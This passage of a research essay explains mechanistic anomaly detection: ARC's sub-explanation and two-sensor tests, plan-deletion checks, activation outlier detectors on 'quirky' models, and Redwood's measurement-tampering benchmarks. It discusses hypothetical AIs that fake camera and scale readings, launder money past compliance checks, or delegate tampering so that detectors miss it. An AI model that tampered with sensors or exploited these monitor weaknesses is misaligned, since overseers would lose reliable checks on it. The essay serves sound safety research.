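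But people may have a rough idea of how much the bad reasons contribute. If they have prepared the trusted set carefully, they can hope that all the bad reasons together account for only a tiny share of the effect. Christiano's procedure needs only an upper bound on that share:

1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on the trusted set, such as the diamond's appearing safe or the reward's being high.
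2. Choose a constant $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of this behaviour that bad reasons could account for.
3. Call a sub-explanation $\pi' \subseteq \pi$ "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. On a new input $x^*$, work out how much of the behaviour each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the smallest figure as the score.

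If $a(\pi', x^*)$ is the fraction of the behaviour on $x^*$ that $\pi'$ accounts for, the score is

$$s(x^*) = \min_{\pi' \text{ plausibly good}} a(\pi', x^*).$$

A low score means that the behaviour might rest on reasons the trusted set could have done without. The score is deliberately pessimistic and never exceeds the fraction of the behaviour that the good reasons account for. This is because leaving out only the bad reasons loses less than $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour, so the complete set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations over which the score takes the minimum. If the explanation is right and $\varepsilon$ is large enough, an input that succeeds only for bad reasons scores zero.

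Suppose four separate reasons explain the financial assistant's reward on its trusted set, with each success due to just one of them. Good forecasts account for 60% of the reward, low trading costs for 30%, price differences between exchanges for 9%, and laundering that the compliance check missed for 1%. The designers know these shares but not which reason is criminal.

| Reason behind the new success | Share of trusted reward | Score at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | Score at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Score at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ |
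|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trading costs | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price differences | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laundering | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a sub-explanation has to cover 98% of the trusted reward. Dropping laundering leaves 99%, but dropping price differences leaves only 91%, so the test flags only laundering. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the requirement falls to 90%, so price differences can be dropped too, and the test falsely flags honest trades that exploit them. On new situations that resemble the trusted set, it would flag one success in ten, and nine out of ten flags would be false. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, no reason can be dropped, so the test misses laundering.

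Scores can also fall between 0 and 1. If three quarters of a profit came from forecasts and one quarter from laundering, the profit would score 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

The example is easy for the method because any $\varepsilon$ in the wide gap between the 1% reason and the 9% reason works. Christiano describes a case with no gap, where $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion but the diamond's stable appearance is due to a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. On an input where the diamond appears safe because of kind number 79,927,168, the test can drop that kind and raise a false alarm. The same would happen with every other kind, so the test would flag every honest input that relied on just one of them.

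Christiano nevertheless calls this sort of false alarm mild and manageable. One remedy is to use a smaller $\varepsilon$, which requires a cleaner trusted set. The other is to ask the AI for a varied collection of plans that rely on the different reasons in about their usual proportions. Dropping one kind of object permanence then removes the explanation for only a billionth of the collection, whereas dropping tampering would remove the explanation for all of a collection whose plans relied on it.

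### Terms of a sum

The procedure also needs a restriction on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano wants choosing one to be like picking terms out of a sum. Take an output $y = u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent, average zero, and have variances of 0.99 and 0.01:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the $u$ term on its own is plausibly good, because it explains 99% of the variance. Suppose that $y$ is 3 on a new input because $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 3, which is 30 times the standard deviation of $v$. The $u$ term explains none of that value, so the test flags the input. To get that result, the sub-explanation had to drop $v$ on every input, including all the trusted ones, leaving 1% of the variance unexplained.

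If sub-explanations could accept or reject individual cases, they could avoid that drawback, and the test would flag every input. This would happen in Neyman's circuit if a proof could exclude a single triple.

Even a proper list of terms causes problems if it is too long. Each plausibly good sub-explanation leaves out at most $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. If there are $M$ of them, and each success rests on one reason, then together they can flag at most a share $M\varepsilon$ of that behaviour. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50 sub-explanations, the bound is only 5%, but with thousands it exceeds 100% and is useless. In the discussion beneath ARC's post, Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the steps that could fail. ARC was then working on a special case in which propagating covariances through a model accurately predicts how much its output varies. An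 effect calculated this way is already a sum of terms.

In one of several attempts to break the procedure in the same discussion, commenter Ramana Kumar worries that a model's idea of a diamond staying put could be alien to ours. The explanation might then cover a new prediction even though the real diamond had gone. Christiano replies that it does no harm if some explanations cover both the training cases and the theft, provided that another covers the training cases alone, because taking the minimum over explanations will select that one. He had tried and failed to construct a concrete situation in which no such explanation exists. He tentatively thought it couldn't happen, but neither of them could settle the matter without a definition of "explanation".

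Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, proposes a model whose deceptive reasoning affects all of its training outputs, so any full explanation has to include that reasoning. Christiano's answer resembles Xu's answer about the model that waits for day 50. If the model always decided to tell the truth in training, a sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the trusted set equally well. If the model later decides to lie about the diamond, the constant no longer predicts its behavior, so the test flags the input.

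Charlie Steiner suspects a regress, because if it takes a second AI to judge whether the first is reasoning normally, something has to judge the second. Christiano points out that finding an explanation and finding a damning sub-explanation are both problems in NP, meaning a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Anyone could therefore verify that a sub-explanation covers the trusted set and fails on the new input, regardless of who or what found it. This protects against false alarms better than against misses, because an input passes whenever the search finds nothing, even if the search was too weak to find a sub-explanation that exists.

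### When the honest solution is new

The false alarms so far all concern inputs like those in the trusted set. Christiano considers another kind much more severe, in which a clever defence against a robber raises the alarm because no robber appeared in training. The model may understand how to stop a robber, so the explanation of its behaviour includes the defence. But the defence accounts for almost none of the trusted behaviour, so the procedure can drop it from the explanation as easily as it can drop tampering. When a robber does arrive, a clever defence and a faked camera feed both score zero, so the procedure can't tell them apart.

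A commenter, Vaniver, argues that this is the typical important case, since people mostly want powerful AI for things nobody has done before. A new drug can't cure a cancer "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano replies with a weaker requirement. The patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, that a healthy patient is in front of the camera, but may *stay healthy* for any reason. In the interview with Filan (2023), Xu condenses this into "for the normal reason, for any reason", meaning that the sensors should work in the usual way but what they measure can come about in any way.

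That slogan is hard to turn into a test because both halves belong to a single chain of causes. Xu first considers leaving part of the chain out of the test. Suppose one network proposes an action, a second predicts what the cameras will show, and a third decides whether the picture contains a diamond. Testing only the last two would ignore any novelty in how the AI came up with its plan. Filan imagines an AI that protected diamonds in training by building walls, but must now beat the devil at chess to keep the diamond. Even with the planning left out, the prediction that the diamond stays safe depends on a chess game, and Xu agrees that this is probably a different mechanism from the one in training.

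Researchers disagree about how often such cases would come up. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, left in January 2025 after becoming very sceptical of its programme, and ARC recommends his series of posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. He can't see how to draw a line that counts this as normal and camera tampering as suspect. His colleagues agreed that the test would flag something as outlandish as nanobots, but Matolcsi also expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful until someone has an algorithm whose false alarms can be counted.

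### Two sensors and a common cause

ARC's proposed repair adds a second sensor. Suppose that a camera watches the diamond and a scale weighs it. In Xu's version, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports it half of the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report it in a quarter of cases. In fact both report it in half. Write $A$ and $B$ for the two readings, each of which is 1 when the sensor reports a diamond and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is

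$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) = \mathbb{E}[AB] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

This is also the variance of the diamond's presence, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, because the diamond makes the readings vary together. The repair uses this agreement to locate the diamond. It traces the causes of each reading backwards and looks for the first cause they share.

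The test now concerns the event that both sensors report a diamond. As before, a sub-explanation must account for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of this event on the trusted set. It must also account for the camera's reading on the new input and, separately, for the scale's reading. Among the sub-explanations that meet these conditions, the test looks for the one that accounts for as little as possible of both sensors reporting a diamond at once on the new input.

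Suppose a robber has faked both readings. The sub-explanation must include "tampering makes the camera look right" and "tampering makes the scale look right" to account for the individual readings. But it can leave out the link from tampering to the *agreement* between the sensors and still explain almost all of the trusted set. If each sensor independently misfires once in a thousand times, both misfire together once in a million, so without that link the sub-explanation misses only about a millionth of the joint reports. On the new input, it accounts for each reading but not for the two together, so the test flags the robbery.

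A clever defence, by contrast, passes no matter how original it is, because every permitted sub-explanation covers the camera's and the scale's readings together. A sub-explanation of the camera's reading has to include the defence, the diamond's resulting safety, and the diamond's appearance on camera. The scale's reading requires the same first two steps. Every sub-explanation must also keep the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because nearly all of the agreement on the trusted set depends on it.

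There is something odd about accepting that the camera is on and that the scale is on while declining to conclude that both are on. When Filan repeats this back to him, Xu concedes that it sounds absurd. It makes more sense for a heuristic estimator, which uses only the arguments it receives. For readings of 0 or 1 there is a one-line proof that

$$AB \geq A + B - 1,$$

and an estimator that respects proofs has to obey this inequality once it receives the proof. The sub-explanation simply omits it. It can afford to, because the diamond explains the agreement on the trusted set without any help from the inequality.

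Xu also gives a small example in which a robber is on the way and a planner can pull any of five levers for $1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, the fourth switches on the camera's reading, and the fifth switches on the scale's reading. If the planner only has to make both sensors report a diamond, it will pull levers four and five for $2. If it must also pass the repaired test, those two levers fail because the link between them is expendable, and the planner has to build the wall for $3.

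Filan objects that tampering also has a common cause, the AI's goal of making it look as though the diamond is there. If the AI is good at achieving its goals, this one explains both readings and their agreement. Xu answers that a goal doesn't produce a reading by itself, so a proper explanation has to describe in more detail how the AI manipulated the camera and how it manipulated the scale. He admits he finds this area confusing.

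The repair also assumes that the sensors have nothing in common except the diamond. Suppose the camera and the scale both report through one computer, which combines their readings into a single "all clear" signal. Their agreement on the trusted set would then come through that signal, and if a robber faked it, the fake could be mistaken for the normal reason. So the designers would have to know a good deal about how their sensors are connected.

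Sensors also change, partly because useful AI would improve them. Filan imagines an AI that keeps two people watching the camera feeds healthy and alert, or helps them talk to each other. Their judgements become more accurate and more closely correlated, which the test might flag as tampering. In Xu's baseline, people design all the improvements themselves. If they add a sixth camera to a system of five, they leave it out of the test until they have collected a new trusted set, using the five old cameras to confirm that all is well. This works if upgrades come slowly and some of the old sensors always stay in place. Xu regards most of the problem as outside the current scope of the research.

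ARC thinks the two-sensor method is plausible for the simple explanations it was studying in 2022, which track means, variances and covariances. Whether the method works for richer explanations depends on details of explanation and attribution that ARC did not have, so ARC set the method aside until it had them.

### Deleting part of a plan

Matolcsi describes a related idea that ARC developed later, which he sees as a descendant of the two-sensor method. It relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose an AI protects the diamond honestly and we delete half of its actions. If locking the door is among them, the robber gets in and every camera shows an empty vault. If the AI instead doctors the cameras and protects nothing, deleting half of its actions may make the cameras inconsistent, with one showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault.

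The test needs a model that can predict sensor readings after any set of actions. It runs the model on various subsets of the proposed plan and flags the plan if the predicted readings for any subset contradict each other.

| Plan | Levers still pulled | Camera | Scale | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 1, 2, 3 | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Build the wall | 1, 2 | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
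| Tamper | 4, 5 | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Tamper | 4 | Diamond | Nothing | No |

The wall passes without any comparison to training, which makes the idea attractive for new situations. Nanobots could pass in the same way, because if deleting half of the defending swarm led to the loss of the diamond, the cameras would show that it was gone.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and may be useful in some cases. His first objection is that nobody knows how to carry it out. If a plan were in English, one could delete sentences from it, but an advanced AI might write its plans in a notation that no human can read. He expects that crude deletions would still be possible, and he supports experiments that add random noise to a model's activations to try to reveal deception. But he doesn't see how heuristic explanations would help. While he was at ARC, researchers working on anomaly detection continued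 to study whether a model was acting for unusual reasons, and the fragility of tampering seemed to him like a later addition.

Another difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with every step of the plan, so a plan with 40 steps has more than a trillion. Matolcsi is not very worried, because an efficient search could probably find a revealing subset. If each step of the tampering affects one sensor, it is enough to delete the steps one at a time, which takes only 40 predictions. The search would be harder if the AI tampered with every sensor twice.

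Tampering is harder to catch when the AI acts through others. It could hire a crew to doctor all the cameras, or build a second AI to do it. Deleting that step leaves every camera undoctored and in agreement, so the plan looks as coherent as an honest one.

One possible answer is to delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, rather than parts of the plan. The explanation would presumably include "the crew will doctor the first camera" and "the crew will doctor the second camera", and dropping one of these produces a contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this was supposed to work. When the AI honestly defends the diamond, the explanation of its success relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity. He has no idea what the cameras would show if one deleted that fact, or whether the resulting picture would be coherent.

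He also doubts that explanations would describe the crew in so much detail. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves, without knowing how the food got there. Explanations of events involving many agents have to take shortcuts like this. But the explanation "the crew's job is to make the cameras show a diamond, and they are good at their job" fits both honest guards and hired tamperers, and it contains no separate steps to delete.

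ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* grants, while discussing other defences against tampering, that building an outside agent is always a simple way to tamper, but it warns against giving up on a method early because of such cases. The outside agent still has to tamper deliberately, which leaves something to detect, and supervisors can watch an AI's actions for signs that it is delegating. This is a reasonable way to order the research, but it is an incomplete answer to the hired crew. Honest plans involve hiring people too, so a supervisor who noticed the hiring would still have to find out what the crew was for.

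Matolcsi's last objection is that the test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber intends to steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects the diamond and all the cameras. If we delete the steps that protect the diamond and the second camera, the robber takes the diamond. The first camera, still protected, shows an empty vault, while the second shows the robber's fake image. Because the readings contradict each other, the test flags the AI even though it did everything right. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when he wrote. The weakness matters because a clever thief is likely to attack the sensors, so honest defenders would often need to protect them.

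Matolcsi finds the lack of any working algorithm more troubling than any of these problems. An ARC researcher who replied to him listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the biggest objections, and said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. The project has made little progress since. ARC's 2026 overview still describes anomaly detection as a valuable way to tell a good world from one where somebody has hacked the cameras, but it contains no replacement for either repair.

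### Sending new situations for review

Christiano argues for pursuing the approach even if it can't tell a clever defence from tampering, mainly because a repair like the two-sensor method might work. He also argues that an AI barred from some kinds of novelty could still be extremely capable. It might carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera through the usual mechanism.

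His remaining, more practical reason is that in some uses it may be acceptable to flag every new kind of situation for people to review. Xu describes to Filan how this would work. The developers put every mechanism from training on an approved list, and the test flags anything else. People inspect each flagged case. If it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list, and if not, they retrain the model with a low reward for what it did. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewers' time, but the same mechanism should not trigger another one. Xu thinks this is adequate for a slowly changing world in which an AI does mostly ordinary things and people can take their time over the exceptions.

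Flagging suspect cases for people to investigate would suit the financial assistant fairly well, since an auditor with a subpoena and a week to investigate might find laundering that the automatic check had missed. It would also help with a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to act against its owners, because they could get the warning in time to shut it down. ARC notes two exceptions. In some high-stakes settings, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and in others, people may have no adequate way to judge a flagged case.

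The diamond falls under the second exception. A reviewer who receives a flagged prediction sees the same reassuring footage whether the AI has outwitted the robber or doctored the cameras. This is why Christiano holds that, for eliciting latent knowledge, the method itself has to handle new situations. If the reviewer rejected every flagged plan while a robber was already at the door, the clever defence would be rejected too.

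## Looking for unusual activations

All of ARC's tests need an explanation of the model's behaviour, and nobody can yet write one for a large trained network. A cruder test, which needs no such explanation, records the model's activations on the trusted set, summarises what they usually look like, and flags any new input whose activations don't fit. It relies on Neyman's intuition that activations differ between honest work and deception. This test runs on existing language models, and several groups have measured how well it works.

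The simplest summary is a mean and a covariance. At a chosen layer, the activations form a vector $x$, which has 4,096 entries in a typical model with 7 or 8 billion weights. From the trusted set one computes the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The suspicion score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

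$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}.$$

Take just two activations that average zero on the trusted set, are uncorrelated, and have variances of 4 and 0.04. The formula becomes

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2}{4} + \frac{x_2^2}{0.04}},$$

so the point (2, 0) lies at distance 1 and the point (0, 1) at distance 5. Measured with a ruler, (2, 0) is further from the average. But the first activation has a standard deviation of 2, which makes a value of 2 ordinary, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a value of 1 is five standard deviations out.

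The inverse matrix also accounts for correlations. If two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) lies at distance 1.0 and the point (1, −1) at 4.5. The second point is farther away because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together on the trusted set, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that ranking inputs by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under a normal distribution fitted to the trusted activations. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, and a trusted set usually contains several kinds of input, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) fitted one normal distribution to the last-layer features of a trained classifier, ignoring which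 class each input belonged to. In most settings, this method did about as well as a version that used the classes.

Neyman's first objection to this approach is that it treats all directions in activation space as equally important, regardless of how much they affect the model's behavior. Mahalanobis distance corrects only for how much activations vary along each direction, so the detector would flag (0, 1) in the example above even if the second activation had no effect on the output. A small change along an influential direction could also produce a reward hack while barely increasing the distance.

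He also argues that outlier detection may work reasonably well when the anomaly is a linear function of the activations, but that we can't assume it is. Suppose three activations always equal 1 or −1, and on the trusted set their product is always 1. That leaves four combinations, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If they are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated, so $\Sigma$ doesn't capture the rule. A new input with activations (−1, −1, −1) breaks the rule, but its distance is $\sqrt{3}$, the same as every trusted input's.

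### Other features and other scores

Some variants use the same activations but score them differently. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted points around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbours. It would catch the broken rule, because the trusted points sit on four corners of a cube and the new one is alone on another. In thousands of dimensions, though, every point is far from every other, so a point's nearest neighbours are less informative.

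Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A detector can count the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. This count is easy to compute, and it is easy to inspect because features often correspond to recognisable concepts. However, harmless inputs on a new topic will also activate new features.

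Attribution patching goes some way towards meeting Neyman's first objection. It asks how much the output would change if one component's activation $a$ were replaced by its average value $\bar{a}$. Running the model again for every component would be slow, so the method estimates the change from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (\bar{a} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

For yes-or-no questions, $L$ can be the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". One backward pass through the network gives estimates for all the components, and the detector then looks for outliers among these effects. An activation that is unusual but has no influence on the answer gets an effect of zero and drops out. (Another family of detectors, closer to the question of shared mechanisms, perturbs the model's weights.)

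### Models with a deliberate quirk

To test a detector, researchers need a model known to give some of its answers for a different reason from the rest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built such models by training them to imitate two characters. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob frequently agree, which makes the task a fair imitation of the general problem.

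Their detector first trained a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from the activations there. The training used only Alice's easy questions, on the assumption that people may have trustworthy data only for easy cases. The detector then computed a Mahalanobis distance, using the probes' outputs as features, to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned to be strongly quirky.

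The names in the prompts might explain that result. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could score perfectly by distinguishing the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test used twelve other names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter, so the names, questions and difficulty level were all new to the detector.

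The extra names made detection harder. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many. This supports the suspicion that the earlier detectors were partly detecting the label.

Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and five kinds of arithmetic. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. They ran the detectors in two settings, online and offline. An online detector has only the trusted set and classifies each new input as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. The online setting corresponds to stopping a dangerous action the first time it happens, and the offline setting to cleaning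 up a problem that has already occurred many times.

The best offline score was quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test activations vary more. If the model answers some test inputs one way and some another, their activations will be spread out along the line between the two groups. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest excess variance. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Two other offline methods, tried only on Mistral, reached 0.828 and 0.778.

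The method works better when a batch contains many anomalies. If half the inputs are shifted by three standard deviations in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 3.25. If only one input in 1,000 is shifted by that much, the variance rises to about 1.009, which is too small an increase to pick out among thousands of directions.

The online detectors did somewhat worse:

| Features | Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
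|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
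| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | – | 0.729 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Probability under the flow | – | 0.581 |
| Probe for misconceptions | Probe output | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrased question | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |

The "effects on a probe" rows use attribution patching to estimate how much a change inside the model would change the output of a probe that predicts the model's answers. A normalising flow is a network that transforms activations into a variable with a simple known distribution. The last two methods, which don't model the trusted set, did badly. One is a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, and the other measures how easily the model changes its answer when the prompt suggests "no". EleutherAI's earlier write-up of the Mistral experiments gives 0.871 instead of 0.816 for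 Mahalanobis distance on activations, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

Results differ oddly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Mahalanobis distance on activations, combined across layers, has an average AUROC of 0.99 on Llama's five arithmetic tasks but 0.49 on the other five, which is no better than guessing. Quantum entropy does a little better on those five, ranging from 0.386 on the science questions to 0.789 on sentiment.

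This is partly because Llama never properly learned to be quirky on some of the tasks, which left no second mechanism for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues name the science and hemisphere questions as failures in one passage and add sentence inference in another. They write that they excluded such cases, but 0.791 is the average over all ten tasks. Without those three, it would be about 0.90. But Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment, where Llama did learn to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

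The answers to the science and population questions were also unbalanced. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for easy science questions and "false" for hard ones. For population, all of Alice's easy answers were "true" and none of her hard ones were. Honest test questions therefore looked unusual compared with the trusted set, even when Bob was not involved. On the science questions with Llama, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365, meaning that it tended to rate Alice as more suspicious than Bob. A detector can still work despite the imbalance, since quantum entropy scored a perfect 1.000 on Mistral's population questions, which had the same defect.

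EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population questions help explain what goes wrong. Halfway through the network, the direction of greatest variation separates Alice's answers from Bob's. The next direction separates easy questions from hard ones, and may just reflect the size of the city. A person looking at the plot can see which difference matters, but Mahalanobis distance combines both into a single number.

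### What the detectors were detecting

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they differed. For quantum entropy, the mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.926 where they agreed and 0.964 where they disagreed. On Llama it was 0.806 and 0.766. So the detectors weren't just responding to wrong answers, which is encouraging because that is the main requirement for a check on reasons.

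The detectors may still have been responding to the character rather than the faulty rule. A model has to represent that a name is Bob-like before it can act on it, and an outlier detector can pick up that representation whether or not the model uses it. Modular addition on Mistral looks like an example. Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob, yet the local outlier factor on its activations had an AUROC of 0.999. If the model did much the same arithmetic for both characters, nearly all of the detector's flags were wrong about the mechanism, though the experiment counted them as successes. This is an example of Neyman's first objection.

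His second objection fits the data as well. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the averages of Alice's and Bob's activations were, relative to the overall spread:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_{\text{Alice, Bob}})}.$$

No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1, so the detectors succeeded roughly where a straight line through activation space would have been enough.

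This was also true of more elaborate methods. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features, so running all three would add almost nothing. Attribution patching was less correlated, at 0.60, and sometimes worked where activations failed. With the local outlier factor, it scored 0.957 on Mistral's sentence-inference task, compared with 0.513 for activations. But it was worse on average, didn't help with that task on Llama, and didn't improve results when simply combined with activations.

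The choice of layer matters too. On Mistral's addition questions, Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.891 across layers and 1.000 at the best one. Finding the best layer requires labelled anomalies, which users of these methods don't have.

Detection was harder on Llama, the more capable of the two models, although one might expect it to get easier as models improve and their internal states become more orderly. Johnston and colleagues note that this result would reverse an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that unusual requests were easier to detect in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers, where it detected adversarial images (pictures altered to fool the classifier) with an AUROC of about 0.8. It did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

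Erik Jenner, who works on experimental anomaly detection, points out a more basic difference between these tests and the real danger. The models in the tests were trained to misbehave on many examples, whereas a scheming model would do something harmful for the first time without having practised it. Its activations might then be stranger than Bob's, because nothing like them had occurred before, or less strange, because training had not created a separate mode for misbehaving. We can't learn from the quirky models which of these would happen.

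### Tampering with several measurements

The other early test of these ideas is closer to reward hacking. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) introduces four sets of texts in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. A case where all the measurements are good is a real positive if the outcome is also good, and a fake positive if the outcome is bad.

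Here the vault is a short Python program. It creates a list containing a diamond, lets a protector and a robber act on it, and then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the code that reports shine and the code that describes the vault, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness.

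In the second dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI with a profit target. Some of the stories include a plan to fool an auditor with a forged bank website and invented transactions. The third dataset, which its creators describe as convoluted, involves rewriting a text when certain conditions hold. The fourth contains programs that pass all their test cases, though some are incorrect.

| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives among them | Model |
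|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, description | 25,000 | 8% | Codegen 350M |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% | Pythia 1.4B |
| Text properties | Three properties of the new text | 5,313 | 2% | MPT 7B |
| Function correctness | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | Codegen 2B |

Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simpler cases in which the measurements always match the truth. The rest is untrusted, and there the detector has access to the measurements but not the truth. The models learn to predict the measurements. They did this well for the diamonds (0.93) and the stories (0.91), and less well for the functions (0.80) and the text properties (0.75), as measured by AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be good. A detector's score is how often it rates a real positive above a fake one.

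One baseline trains the model on the trusted part alone and hopes that it learns to recognise the truth and not just good measurements. On the trusted part these are the same thing, so nothing in the data favours the truth. Another trains on everything and hopes that the model is less confident about faked measurements. Roger and colleagues compared these with several cleverer methods, most of which train a linear probe on the activations of a model that already predicts the measurements:

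- Dirtiness probing is the nearest to looking for outliers. The probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look even less like the trusted ones than real positives do.
- Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed attempts. When one measurement is good and another is bad, something has probably interfered, so the probe learns to recognise such cases and then looks for the same signs where all the measurements are good.
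- Probing after concept erasure first deletes the direction in the activations that predicts good measurements, then trains a probe for the truth on what is left.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model to predict whether all the measurements are good, but leaves out the untrusted cases where they aren't. The model should then rely on the one fact that makes every measurement good, without learning to add up separate signs of tampering.

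The last method roughly resembles ARC's two-sensor repair, which also tries to remove the link between separate acts of tampering and the sensors' agreement. Christiano helped devise it and the probe for evidence of tampering.

On the diamonds, all four methods beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did in absolute terms. According to its results section, none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in its summary table all four did. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A probe trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means it tended to rank the frauds higher. Probing for evidence of tampering also did best on the text properties, though again well short of the ceiling. On the functions, the most realistic of the four settings, no method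 clearly beat the baselines.

Roger and colleagues could not say whether the methods or the datasets were to blame for the failures. The text and function datasets include no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, although real tampering probably would include some. But the diamond dataset is easier than it could be, because its validation set excludes vaults where the diamond is safe and at least one measurement would have been good without it. These vaults, which made up half of the generated data, include cases where an AI both protects the diamond and tampers with a sensor. Excluding them is defensible if the aim is to discourage tampering of any kind, but it removes many of the mixed cases that are hardest for ARC's theory.

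Few people have used the benchmark since. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by members of the Redwood team, argued that detecting measurement tampering should be easier than the general problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one, which OpenAI had begun to study. The most developed later attempt is ACE, a method that Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Because the trusted data is not enough to distinguish the truth from good measurements, ACE is designed to learn both.

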